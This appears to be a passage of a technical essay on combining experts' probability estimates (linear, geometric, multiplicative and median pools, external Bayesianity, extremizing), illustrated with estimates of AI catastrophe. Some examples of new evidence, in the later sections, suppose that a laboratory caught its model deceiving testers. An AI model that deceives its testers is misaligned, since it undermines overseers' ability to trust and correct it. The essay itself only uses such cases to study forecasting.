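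If the experts' odds are multiplied together, a single answer of exactly zero makes the result zero, whatever everyone else thinks. Grilo found that seven of 163 participants in the 2022 tournament gave zero for human extinction from AI. Organisers can replace the zeros with some tiny number, but the result depends on which number they choose. On a panel of three, replacing a single zero with one in a billion rather than one in a million makes the pooled odds ten times lower. Among 163 people, making the same change for all seven zeros lowers the pooled odds by about a quarter.

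### A theorem in favour of the linear pool

One way to choose a rule is to list the properties a good rule should have and find out which rules have them. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, set out the best-known result of this kind, which Aczél and Wagner published in 1980 and McConway in 1981. It uses two conditions:

- Unanimity preservation: if all the experts have the same opinions, the pool has those opinions too.
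- Eventwise independence: the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.

If there are more than two possible worlds (complete ways things could turn out), linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both conditions.

A single yes-or-no question has only two possible worlds, and in that case the geometric pool also satisfies both conditions. The theorem matters once a survey distinguishes more outcomes, such as extinction, a catastrophe that some people survive, and neither. Suppose A splits the 0.1% evenly between the two kinds of catastrophe, while B gives 19% to extinction and 1% to the survivable kind. The geometric pool over these three outcomes gives the two catastrophes a combined probability of 1.3%, but it gave 1.6% when the survey asked about catastrophe as a whole, even though the experts' beliefs are the same. The linear pool gives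 10% in both cases.

The main practical argument for eventwise independence is that, without it, someone who wanted a lower figure could get one by asking for more detail about the ways a catastrophe might happen. McConway proved that an aggregation rule is immune to such changes in the list of questions if and only if it has eventwise independence. Eventwise independence also makes a panel's work easier by letting it deal with one event at a time.

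Organisers who use the geometric pool could pool each event separately, without rescaling, but the resulting probabilities may not sum to 100%. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. Each expert gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Pooling the odds of each outcome separately gives each one 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

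The case against eventwise independence is that an expert's belief about one event can carry information about another. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and divides nearly all the probability equally between the other two. A second expert looks under the second bed, sees nothing, and does the same with the first and third. Together, their observations make it almost certain that the monster is under the third bed. Each expert gives that bed 49.98%, so the linear pool does too, while the geometric pool gives it 94.6%.

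Eventwise independence also requires a panel to keep each expert's weight the same for every event. A biologist can't count for more on engineered diseases and a computer scientist for more on AI, because pooled probabilities with varying weights may break the rules of probability. Dietrich and List add that the condition makes little sense for artificial combinations of events, such as "snow or wind". They see no reason why the pooled probability of that combination should depend only on what experts say about it, when the experts also have views about snow and wind separately.

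External Bayesianity is the property that pooling gives the same result whether experts pool before or after updating on shared evidence. No formula can combine this property with the linear pool's immunity unless it copies one expert. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports this conflict and a sceptical response from the statisticians Lindley, Genest and Zidek. They argued that a pool needn't behave as a person's beliefs should, because it doesn't represent any one person's beliefs.

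Whether averaging is appropriate then depends largely on why the regulator wants the number. Dietrich and List think the linear pool can be justified as a fair way to represent a panel's views, but not as a way to find the truth.

### Which expert has the evidence?

That verdict is too harsh, because the linear pool gives exactly the right answer in one situation. Suppose the regulator is sure that one expert is well calibrated and has taken everything into account, and that the other adds nothing, but cannot tell which is which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the linear pool on this basis, treating experts as rival models, one of which is roughly correct. The weights in the pool are then the probabilities that each expert is right. If A and B are equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is half of 0.1% plus half of 20%, or about 10%.

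This argument should appeal to a regulator, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability of catastrophe. If there is a 50% chance that B is right, the regulator's expected death toll is at least half of B's, even if A puts the probability at one in a trillion.

A commenter on the post replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says one in ten. The linear pool is about 1%, which would make lottery tickets a good investment. The mistake is giving the tenth person a one-in-ten chance of being right, which nobody who knows how lotteries work would do.

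But the same numbers can come from a case where the others should defer to the outlier. Suppose the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people look at the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid, and says one in ten. A regulator who sees only the numbers can't tell the two cases apart.

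A more general weakness of the rival-models argument is that it assumes the other experts add nothing. It is more likely that AI experts each have a piece of the evidence, and the case for the geometric pool is stronger if they do. Evidence multiplies odds, so if the experts share a prior, the geometric pool is the result of updating that prior by the geometric mean of their likelihood ratios. Suppose A and B both started at 1%. A's evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of about 1/10, and B's a ratio of about 25. The geometric mean of those ratios is about 1.6, which raises the shared prior from 1% to 1.6%.

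The geometric pool also gives more influence to extreme answers, which helps if people give extreme answers because they know more. One commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* tested this with a simulation in which experts looked at the same developing evidence at different random times. Those who looked later knew more and tended to be more extreme, and the geometric pool was more accurate than the linear pool. Neyman's thesis reports that the geometric pool has typically beaten the linear pool on real forecasts too.

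But the simulation started at 50%, where better-informed experts give more extreme answers. When the starting point is close to zero, an extreme answer can be uninformed. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of estimating the chance that 20 flips of a coin will produce one particular sequence of heads and tails. An expert who says "one in a million" has no special knowledge, since that is roughly the chance of any sequence with a fair coin, while an expert who says "10%" is claiming to know something remarkable.

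Human extinction may be more like the coin sequence than the simulation. If 0.1% is a sensible starting probability, then A has learned nothing that would change it and B has learned a great deal, even though A's probability is more extreme. Yet the geometric pool is much closer to A's probability than to B's.

In *Occam's Razor in Pooling of Probability Densities*, Kárný (2026) derives a hybrid that pools opinions geometrically where they overlap and then joins the results linearly. It is meant for groups whose opinions barely overlap, such as echo chambers. On the single yes-or-no question of catastrophe, A and B both give some probability to each answer, so their opinions overlap completely and the hybrid reduces to the geometric pool. In *Opinion Pooling*, a recent survey of the field, Elkin and Pettigrew find that no one strategy works for every occasion.

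### Pushing the average further

The linear pool, the geometric pool and the median all lie between the lowest answer and the highest, but sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value. Before any flips, the probability of heads is 1/2, and an expert who has seen one flip come up heads should raise it to 2/3. If two experts saw the same flip, the right pooled answer is 2/3. If each saw a different flip and both came up heads, it is 3/4, which is higher than either expert's answer, because together they have twice the evidence.

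Extremizing corrects for this. It pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of √3, about 1.73, a forecast of 70% becomes 81% and a forecast of 30% becomes 19%.

Tests on questions with known answers mostly support extremizing. *Aggregating forecasts* reports that Satopää and colleagues got the best results on real forecasts with a power between 1.16 and 3.92, though they chose it after seeing the outcomes. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) is a stricter test because it fixed the power at √3 in advance. Its system averages ten runs of a language model, and extremizing improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. Extremizing would also have improved superforecasters' answers, with a best power of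 1.72.

A later paper partly by the same researchers, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. The same kind of correction, applied to another language-model forecaster on newer questions, made its Brier score 1.7% worse and its answers to related questions less consistent. For example, a power of √3 lowers three rival outcomes from 33% each to 23% each, leaving a total of 69%. Theory doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows only that a small push is more likely to help than to harm.

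For AI catastrophe, the first difficulty is knowing which way to push the average. The coin's prior was 50%, so pushing away from the prior was the same as pushing away from 50%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, argue that the average should be pushed away from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so if several forecasters with separate evidence all say 30%, the pooled forecast should probably go up towards 40%. Pushing it away from 50% would lower it.

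The result of pushing a pooled forecast of 2% depends heavily on the starting point. With a power of √3, pushing it away from 50% gives 0.12%, while pushing it away from a shared prior of 0.1% gives 16%. If the prior was itself 2%, the forecast shouldn't move. A and B's geometric pool is 1.6%, and pushing that away from 50% gives 0.08%, which is lower than either of their own estimates.

In other fields the organisers can estimate the prior. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) suggests using the average outcome over many similar problems, but there are no past AI catastrophes to average. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) assumed that each extra expert adds less information than the one before, and looked for rules that do well in the worst case. They found that extremizing away from a known prior is substantially better than averaging,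 but that no rule can do substantially better than averaging when only the forecasts are known. The power of √3 comes from this work, where it applies to a large panel with a known prior and to averages of quantities such as economic growth, so using it on odds already goes beyond their result.

The other difficulty is that AI experts share much of their evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues give a model in which shared evidence can reverse the correction. Suppose two experts start out thinking every loan default rate equally likely, and each looks at two loans. One sees two defaults and gives the next loan a 75% chance of default, while the other sees one default and says 50%. Their average is 62.5%. If they looked at four different loans, they saw three defaults in four, and the right answer is 67%. If they both looked at one of the defaulted loans, they saw two defaults in three, and the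 right answer is 60%, which is closer than the average to the 50% they started from. Experts who have read the same papers and watched the same AI models are probably nearer to this second case.

Success on resolved questions is weak evidence that a correction works for forecasts as low as 2%. In the tests of *AIA Forecaster*, the largest gains came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. Cutting a forecast from 2% to 0.12% improves its Brier score by only 0.0004 if the event doesn't happen, so a correction could be badly wrong about rare disasters and still score well on average.

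## Does it matter whether experts are pooled before or after new evidence?

Averaging experts' probabilities before new evidence can give a different result from averaging them afterward. Suppose a regulator has already averaged A's 0.1% and B's 20% when new research comes out, and both experts again give it a likelihood ratio of 4. If the regulator applies that ratio to the average, the forecast rises to about 31%. If A and B update first and the regulator then averages their new answers, it rises to only about 25%.

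With the linear pool, the result depends on the order. If the experts are pooled first, the average of 0.1% and 20% is 10.05%, or odds of about 1:9, and multiplying those odds by 4 gives a probability of 30.9%. If the experts update first, A moves to 0.4% and B to 50%, and their average is 25.2%.

With the geometric pool, the order makes no difference. A and B's pooled odds are about 1:63, and multiplying them by 4 gives about 1:16, a probability of 6%. If the experts update first, their odds become 4:999 and 1:1, and the geometric mean of those is also about 1:16. The table also includes a case with three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 4.

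| Rule and evidence | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, one finding | 30.9% | 25.2% |
| Linear pool, three findings | 87.7% | 50.1% |
| Geometric pool, one finding | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Geometric pool, three findings | 50.3% | 50.3% |

These gaps could change a decision. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a company that is liable for a harm if its board's collective probability of that harm was above some threshold. If the threshold were 30% and the board consisted of A and B, the company's liability under linear pooling would depend on whether their probabilities were pooled before or after the new evidence.

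### The definition and the proof

Albert Madansky proposed external Bayesianity in 1964 as the condition that the order of pooling and updating on shared evidence makes no difference, and Dietrich and List state it formally. Each expert i gives every possible world ω a probability pᵢ(ω). The evidence has a likelihood L(ω), the probability of seeing it if ω is the actual world. Updating multiplies each p(ω) by L(ω) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If pᴸ stands for the updated version of p, and F for the pooling rule, then F is externally Bayesian when

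F(p₁ᴸ, …, pₙᴸ) = F(p₁, …, pₙ)ᴸ

for all the opinions the experts might hold and every likelihood L. The same L applies to every expert, so the condition only covers evidence that they all interpret in the same way.

The proof for the geometric pool takes one line on a yes-or-no question. Shared evidence with likelihood ratio r turns each expert's odds o into o × r, so pooling the updated odds gives

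(o₁r)^w₁ × … × (oₙr)^wₙ = (o₁^w₁ × … × oₙ^wₙ) × r^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

If the weights sum to 1, the last factor is r, and the right-hand side is the old pooled odds updated on the evidence. With more than two worlds, the same argument works with L(ω) in place of r, and the rescaling at the end doesn't affect the result.

This works only if the weights sum to 1. If A and B each had a weight of 1, the last factor would be r², and one finding with a ratio of 4 would count as a ratio of 16. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* explains the proof intuitively by treating the logarithm of the odds as an amount of evidence. A shared finding adds the same amount to every expert's total, so it adds that amount to their average too.

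### Why the linear pool gives two answers

The linear pool gives different answers depending on whether experts are pooled before or after the evidence, because updating the average changes how much each expert counts. Suppose the findings had a 40% chance of appearing if the world is heading for catastrophe and a 10% chance if it isn't. B, who put catastrophe at 20%, would have given the findings a 16% chance of appearing, while A would have given them just over 10%. Because B gave the findings a higher probability, applying Bayes' rule to the average increases B's weight relative to A's.

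Elkin and Pettigrew give the exact formula, which the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968. If E is the evidence, then

A's new weight = w_A × P_A(E) / (w_A × P_A(E) + w_B × P_B(E))

A's weight falls from 50% to 38.5%, and B's rises to 61.5%. Averaging the updated answers of 0.4% and 50% with the new weights gives 30.9%, the same result the regulator got by updating the average. Averaging them with the old weights gives 25.2%. After three such findings B has 93% of the weight, which is why the gap in the table becomes so large.

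Madansky proved that pooling before new evidence and pooling after it give the same result only in special cases. With two experts, one must have all the weight, or both must have given the evidence the same probability, or both must agree on the event's probability after seeing the evidence. A and B meet none of these conditions.

Philosophers disagree about whether it is a fault that averaging experts' probabilities before new evidence can give a different result from averaging them afterward. Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019), argues that anyone who accepts Bayesian updating must treat it as a "death penalty for the averaging rule". Elkin and Pettigrew are more forgiving. In their example, two equally expert racegoers, Daniel and Fang, disagree about yesterday's race. Daniel thinks a horse called Sugar very probably won, and Fang thinks she very probably lost. They then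 learn that she won. Daniel now has the better record, so it seems right to give his opinion about today's race more weight.

The case for reweighting depends on what the weights mean. If they are the probabilities that each expert has the right model of the world, as in the best argument for the linear pool, then Bayes' rule should change them and 30.9% is the right answer. It would then be a mistake for a repeated survey to report an equally weighted mean every time, because that averages the new answers with the old weights. But if equal weights are meant to give each expert an equal say, the reweighting is hard to defend, because B would gain influence at A's expense without anyone having decided on it.

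Moving the weights this quickly is also risky in practice, because the findings may not be independent. A and B agree about what the findings mean, so B predicted them better only because B had a higher prior. Three independent successful predictions would be a fair reason to trust that prior more. But if the three papers all describe the same AI model, they are closer to one success than to three, and raising B's weight to 93% would be a serious overreaction.

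The geometric pool has the opposite weakness, because with fixed weights nobody gains influence by predicting the evidence well. If the organisers rewarded B anyway by using the weights of 38.5% and 61.5% after the first finding, the geometric pool would be 10.6% instead of 6.0%. That may be a better forecast, but it differs from the result of updating the old pooled figure, so the method would no longer be externally Bayesian.

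### Is the geometric pool the only rule that works?

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions, the geometric pool with weights summing to 1 is the only externally Bayesian formula. The main condition, described in *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), is that the pooled value for each outcome, before rescaling, may depend only on that outcome and the values the experts give it. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, then described all externally Bayesian formulas and worked out when they must be geometric.

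Later writers sometimes leave out the extra conditions. For example, *LLM-Prior* (2025), which proposes a way to obtain priors from language models and combine them, describes the geometric pool as the only externally Bayesian rule. Dietrich and List explain that without these conditions, the experts' weights can depend on their opinions, as long as shared evidence can't change the weights. They consider the conditions technical and not compelling in themselves.

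The median is an exception. On a yes-or-no question, shared evidence multiplies every expert's odds by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. With an odd number of experts, the same person therefore stays in the middle. If A, B and an expert C who says 1% all update on a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4, the median goes from 1% to 3.9%, whether they are pooled before or after the update. The median is in effect a geometric pool that gives all the weight to the middle expert. With an even number of experts, it averages the middle two, so whether pooling or updating comes first can matter slightly.

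Surveys like LEAP that report medians therefore already have the property, or very nearly have it, on a single yes-or-no question. Dietrich shows that the exceptions disappear when there are more than two possible worlds and the rule must also handle evidence that eliminates some of them. He needs only two further conditions. The pooled opinion must give every world equal probability when all the experts do, and it must never jump when the experts' opinions change slightly.

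Reporting a range instead of one number also makes the order irrelevant. A and B's answers run from 0.1% to 20% before the finding and from 0.4% to 50% after it, and updating the ends of the old range gives the new one. Stewart and Ojea Quintana show in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning* that this also works for several other kinds of updating. A range can satisfy both external Bayesianity and eventwise independence, which a formula that gives a single number can do only by copying one expert. But one expert with an extreme opinion can set an end of the range.

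### Evidence that only some experts have

So far A and B have read the same research. Dietrich asks what happens when only some members of a group learn new information, and distinguishes six kinds of group Bayesianism. They differ in who learns the information and whether the group already assigns it a probability.

A survey can illustrate the second distinction. Suppose it asks for the probabilities of a catastrophe before 2040, a catastrophe later, and no catastrophe. If 2040 arrives without a catastrophe, everyone can cross out the first option and rescale the other two. But if a laboratory publishes a worrying paper on deception, which isn't one of the survey's outcomes, the experts have to judge how likely the paper was under each of the three outcomes. The table gives the rules that work in each case, assuming the two further conditions above.

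| Who may learn the information | The group has a probability for it | The group has no probability for it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Geometric, with at least one weight above zero | Geometric, with weights summing to 1 |
| One expert only | Geometric, with every weight above zero | Multiplicative pool |
| Any number of experts | Geometric, with every weight above zero | No rule works |

In the middle column, the weights can have any sum, because ruling out an option doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. The sum does matter in the right-hand column. The multiplicative pool gives every expert a weight of 1, so it counts each expert's private evidence in full.

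No formula that uses only the experts' probabilities can update the pooled estimate correctly in every case, because the right update also depends on whether the experts saw the same evidence. Suppose A moves from 0.1% to 0.4% and B moves from 20% to 50%. Their geometric pool starts at 1.6%. If they read the same finding, with a likelihood ratio of 4, the pool should rise to 6%. If they read two independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 4 each, the combined ratio is 16 and the pool should rise to 20%. The regulator sees the same probabilities from A and B in both cases.

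AI experts are in this position, since they read many of the same papers but some also see unpublished results. Dietrich suggests that, strictly speaking, information is almost never public, because even two people who watch the same car arrive see it from slightly different angles. He points out that the impossibility arises only because the group has no probability for some of what its members learn. In theory, a survey could avoid the impossibility by asking about every finding that might be published, but it would be too long for any expert to complete.

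### Learning from the experts' opinions

We can also test a pool by checking whether it gives the answer an ideal Bayesian would reach by treating the experts' opinions as evidence. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, found conditions under which the geometric pool does. The experts must start from a common prior, each must learn a true fact from a known list of possibilities, and they must report their probabilities for every possible world, not just for one event. The geometric pool then gives the same result as updating the common prior on all the experts' evidence together. The linear pool does so only if the experts all learned the same thing.

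In one of their examples, four worlds are equally likely. The first expert learns that the actual world is number 1, 2 or 3, and the second learns that it is number 1 or 4. Their combined evidence proves that it is number 1. The geometric pool gives that world 100%, while the linear pool gives it only 42%.

The geometric pool succeeds here because each expert assigns zero probability to the worlds their evidence rules out, and a single zero removes a world from the pool. It gives the right answer with any positive weights that sum to 1, even if the best-informed expert has the smallest weight.

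In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg raise three objections. First, the harmonic pool, which uses another kind of average, passes the same test. Second, if the experts have different priors, the result depends on a pool of those priors, which may not suit someone who wants only the experts' evidence. Third, an expert who reports a probability for every possible world has usually revealed their evidence already, so it would be easier to ask for the evidence directly.

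The second objection matters most for AI, because A and B differ only in their priors. Baccelli and Stewart quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who argued that pooling makes sense as an indirect exchange of information, "but not if we are talking about 'innate' differences in priors". Baccelli and Stewart's theorem also doesn't apply to a headline probability of catastrophe, because an answer of 0.4% or 50% doesn't rule out any possibility.

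Pettigrew and Weisberg also show that geometric pooling after people update can undercount evidence that makes some possibilities less likely without ruling them out. For example, two people with the same prior are estimating a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 flips, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. The geometric pool of their opinions is what either would believe after seeing 50 heads in 100 flips, but together they have seen 100 heads in 200. The pool reflects the right proportion of heads but only half the evidence.

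### What a repeated survey gains

External Bayesianity is still useful to anyone who repeats the same survey. If a panel reports in June and its members agree in July that a new finding has a likelihood ratio of 4, the organisers can multiply June's pooled odds by 4 and get the same answer that a new survey would give.

The agreed ratio can also serve as a check. If the experts say the finding should have a ratio of 4 but the pooled odds only double in the next survey, different people may have answered, some may have had other news, or the experts may not have updated as they said they would. This comparison isn't possible if a survey asks only for headline probabilities.

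The property also leaves less room for strategic timing, as Dietrich and List point out. If a regulator used the linear pool and updated the published average when there was news, an AI company that wanted a low figure would release an alarming finding before the panel reported, so that the result would be 25.2% instead of 30.9%. It would hold back a reassuring finding with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 until afterwards, for a result of 2.7% instead of 3.0%. With the geometric pool, the timing would not change the result.

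It could still gain by never releasing the alarming finding. The experts can also distort the result by misreporting their beliefs. If A claimed to believe one in a million instead of 0.1%, the geometric pool of A and B would fall from 1.6% to 0.05%. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) applies an impossibility result from automated trading to this kind of manipulation in externally Bayesian pools.

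All these benefits depend on the experts agreeing about the likelihoods, which they often don't. When the laboratory in the earlier example caught its model deceiving testers, B gave the news a likelihood ratio of 3 and A gave it 1/2. A regulator updating the geometric pool of 1.6% would have to choose between B's ratio, which would raise it to 4.5%, and A's, which would lower it to 0.8%. Asking both experts again and pooling their answers gives 1.9%, but external Bayesianity provides no reason to prefer that figure, because the experts don't share a likelihood.

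How experts describe the evidence can matter too. A leaked report might make it more likely that a model deceived its testers without proving that it did. Jeffrey conditioning is a version of Bayesian updating for such uncertain evidence. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, shows that externally Bayesian rules give the same result whether experts are pooled before or after the update, if the experts agree by what factor the news changes the odds. This isn't guaranteed if they agree only on the new probability, such as "90% sure that the model was deceptive", because experts who started with different opinions would need news of different strengths to reach the same 90%. People running a survey who want to update its pooled figure should therefore ask experts for the ratio of new to old odds.

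An externally Bayesian pool can still give a badly wrong answer. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) argue in *Every pooling rule has its world* that conditions like external Bayesianity don't settle which rule is correct, because that depends on how the experts arrived at their answers. For example, if two experts share a prior of 50% and each reports 80% after seeing independent evidence, the right answer is 94%, but the geometric pool stays at 80%.

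Even a rule that ignores all but one expert is externally Bayesian, provided that expert follows Bayes' rule. A regulator who always copied A would go from 0.1% to 0.4% whether they copied A before or after the update, and would never use anything B knew.

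## Can the group's evidence be combined apart from its priors?

Suppose two experts each put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The linear pool, the geometric pool and the median of their answers are all 10%, so a survey using any of these rules would report 10%. Whether that is the right conclusion depends on how the experts reached their estimates.

| How both experts reached 10% | Likelihood ratio of each expert's evidence | What the group should conclude |
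|---|---|---|
| Began at 10% and learned nothing that changed it | 1 | 10% |
| Began at 1%, then saw independent evidence | 11 | 55% |
| Began at 1%, then saw the same evidence | 11 | 10% |
| Began at 50%, then saw independent evidence | 1/9 | 1.2% |

In the second row, each expert's odds rose from 1:99 to 1:9, which implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply 1:99 by 11 twice and get 121:99, or a probability of 55%. In the third row, both experts saw the same piece of evidence, so it counts only once.

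The group's answer falls to 1.2% when the experts start from a higher prior, because experts who go from 50% to 10% must have seen reassuring evidence. Two independent pieces of such evidence lower the probability more than one does.

### Reporting a prior and a posterior

A group can combine its members' evidence without anyone having to describe it, as Dietrich showed in *Bayesian Group Belief* (2010). Each member reports only a prior and a posterior. The members may have different priors. For a yes-or-no question, the rule is:

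group posterior odds = group prior odds × (expert 1's posterior odds / expert 1's prior odds) × … × (expert n's posterior odds / expert n's prior odds)

By Bayes' rule, each bracket is the likelihood ratio of that expert's evidence. The formula is a multiplicative pool with a correction for the priors. Without the correction, multiplying the odds of two experts who both say 10% gives 1.2% whatever their priors were, as if both had started at 50%.

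Dietrich derives the formula from four assumptions:

- Each member updates by Bayes' rule.
- The group's opinion is what Bayes' rule gives for all the members' evidence together.
- The group accepts each member's own judgment of how probable that member's evidence was under each hypothesis.
- The members' evidence is independent once we know which hypothesis is true.

The last assumption allows the evidence to be correlated, as long as the correlation comes only from whether the hypothesis is true. If a defendant is guilty, two jurors may both notice nervous behaviour caused by that guilt. The formula fails only if their observations are also linked in some other way, such as both jurors having heard the same witness.

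Dietrich defends the third assumption on practical grounds. One juror may notice a suspicious smile that the others wouldn't recognise as suspicious, so the others can't assign it a likelihood themselves. Evidence can also be too complicated to explain in the time available. Evidence about AI may also be confidential. A laboratory employee could report that unpublished results had multiplied their odds by 5 without revealing the results.

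The drawback of the formula is that the group can't check anyone's interpretation of the evidence. Suppose ten experts share a prior of 0.1% and have no private evidence, while an eleventh has moved from 0.1% to 50%. The formula puts the whole group at 50%, compared with 4.6% for the linear pool and 0.19% for the geometric pool. If the eleventh expert has found something real, 50% is right and both averages are far too low. But if that expert has misread an ambiguous result, the formula passes the mistake on to the whole group.

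### The group still needs a prior

When everyone has the same prior, the group can adopt it. A and B have different priors, so the group has no obvious one to adopt. Suppose A has moved from 0.1% to 0.4% and B from 20% to 50%, so that each has a likelihood ratio of 4. The table shows the group's resulting probability.

| Group prior | A and B saw the same evidence (combined ratio 4) | Their evidence was independent (combined ratio 16) |
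|---|---|---|
| A's prior, 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Geometric pool of the priors, 1.6% | 6.0% | 20% |
| Linear pool of the priors, 10% | 31% | 64% |
| B's prior, 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Even odds, 50% | 80% | 94% |

The group's odds are 4 times higher if the experts have independent evidence rather than the same evidence, and 250 times higher with B's prior than with A's. The formula shows the disagreement in the first column but doesn't resolve it. The organisers could leave that column blank, publish the combined ratio and let readers supply their own priors. A reader who starts at 1% would then finish between about 4% and 14%, depending on how independent the evidence was.

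Dietrich suggests several ways to choose the group's prior. One is to treat all the hypotheses as equally probable, but for AI catastrophe this gives 50%, or two-thirds if the survey lists extinction and survivable catastrophe separately. Another is to appoint someone to choose the prior, which Dietrich admits is rather arbitrary and undemocratic. A shortcut is to leave the group prior out of the formula, which amounts to using even odds. That is a fair approximation if the combined evidence is strong enough to outweigh any sensible prior, but for A and B a ratio of 16 is far too weak.

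The remaining option is to pool the members' priors by one of the ordinary rules. Dietrich argues that this is easier than the original problem of pooling their posteriors. The priors in this model rest only on information that everyone has, so there is no need to give better-informed people more weight. The group can also adopt a unanimous prior more safely than a unanimous posterior. If everyone's prior is 1%, the group's should be 1%, but if everyone's posterior is 10%, the group's may need to be 55%.

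Dietrich prefers to pool the priors with the geometric pool or another externally Bayesian rule. The group's probability is then also the same whether one member or every member sees a finding, as long as the group learns of it. With a linear pool of the priors, the group's probability would be 30.9% if only A saw a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4, but 25.2% if both A and B saw it.

The game theorist John Harsanyi would have denied that the problem exists. He held that rational people's beliefs differ only because their information differs, so anyone who traced their opinions back far enough would reach a prior that everyone shares. Dietrich disagrees, and adds that the idea would be of little practical use even if true, because nobody remembers the opinions they held before birth. A and B would still have to report the priors they have now.

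### Morris's rule and its critics

Decision analysts had been arguing for decades before Dietrich's paper about whether to combine probabilities by multiplying them. Peter Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) set out a Bayesian theory of how to use experts. In his sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), a decision maker who consults one expert about an uncertain quantity corrects the expert's stated probabilities for any expected bias, then multiplies them by the decision maker's own prior and rescales the result. A similar rule covers several experts. Bordley's *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments* (1982) derived a multiplicative formula from axioms, and Morris's *An Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution* (1983) tried to use axioms to better justify his own theory.

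Critics found faults in the axioms. In 1986 *Management Science* published four papers on them and a rejoinder, with an introduction titled *Expert Resolution*. Schervish, in *Comments on Some Axioms for Combining Expert Judgments*, showed that the axioms contradict one another. Lindley, in *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution*, argued that one of them was unsatisfactory because it made the treatment of separate outcomes conflict with that of continuous quantities.

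Both objections concern Morris's derivation, and a rule can be right even if an argument for it fails. Dietrich later derived a multiplicative rule from different assumptions. Clemen's objection in *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* is more lasting because it applies to the rule itself, which gives the decision maker no way to allow for dependence between their own opinion and the expert's.

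Suppose a regulator starts at 1%, reads three papers and moves to 10%. The regulator then consults an expert who has read the same three papers and made the same move. Multiplying the regulator's odds by the expert's ratio of 11 gives 55%, although the regulator has learned nothing new. To avoid this double counting, the regulator would have to estimate, given everything they already know, how likely the expert was to say 10% if the world is heading for catastrophe and if it isn't. Morris had introduced the rule to avoid this complicated judgment, but Clemen concluded that a decision maker can't correct the expert's opinion properly without it.

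In the supra-Bayesian approach, which Jacobs reviews in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, the decision maker treats the experts' opinions as data and updates on them by Bayes' rule. In principle, this can handle any kind of dependence among the opinions. Dietrich objects that a group would first have to agree on the prior and likelihoods, which could be a harder pooling problem than the one it started with.

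### How much of the evidence do experts share?

Dietrich and List recommend the geometric pool for opinions based on shared information and the multiplicative pool for opinions based on private information. AI experts have both kinds of information.

What lies between the two rules is easier to see in log odds. An expert's update is the change in their log odds. The group should add the average of the experts' updates to the log odds of its prior if all the evidence is shared, and the sum if all of it is independent.

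When experts' evidence partly overlaps, statisticians often assume that each expert's evidence is equally strong and follows a bell curve, and that the evidence of every pair of experts has the same correlation ρ once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Under those assumptions, n experts provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts, so the group should multiply the average update by that number. The table shows the results for two experts who each moved from 1% to 10%, and for a hundred experts who each moved from 9% to 10%.

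| Correlation ρ | Two experts, 1% to 10% | A hundred experts, 9% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 55% | 99.99% |
| 0.05 | 49% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 35% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 (wholly shared) | 10% | 10% |

If a hundred experts have each become only slightly more inclined to expect catastrophe, combining their evidence as though it were independent makes catastrophe a near certainty. With a correlation of only 0.2, their evidence is worth that of fewer than five independent experts, and the combined probability is 15%. Multiplying likelihood ratios across a large panel is therefore reckless unless the organisers are sure that the evidence is independent. This sensitivity has long been known. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* modelled correlated sources and found that the combined result depends heavily on the dependence between them.

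A weather service could estimate ρ by checking how often its forecasters are wrong together, but nobody can do this for AI catastrophe. The experts have read much of the same material, which suggests that ρ is much closer to 1 than to 0. This favours averaging their updates, or perhaps using a combined update slightly larger than the average.

The correct combined update lies between the average and the sum of the experts' log-odds updates only if the shared and private evidence point the same way. Suppose two experts start at 1% and read the same alarming paper, with a likelihood ratio of 33. Each has also seen a different reassuring result, with a ratio of 1/3, so both report 10%. The combined ratio is 33 × 1/3 × 1/3, or about 3.7, which puts the group at only 3.6%. Averaging the updates gives 10% because it in effect counts only one of the two reassuring results.

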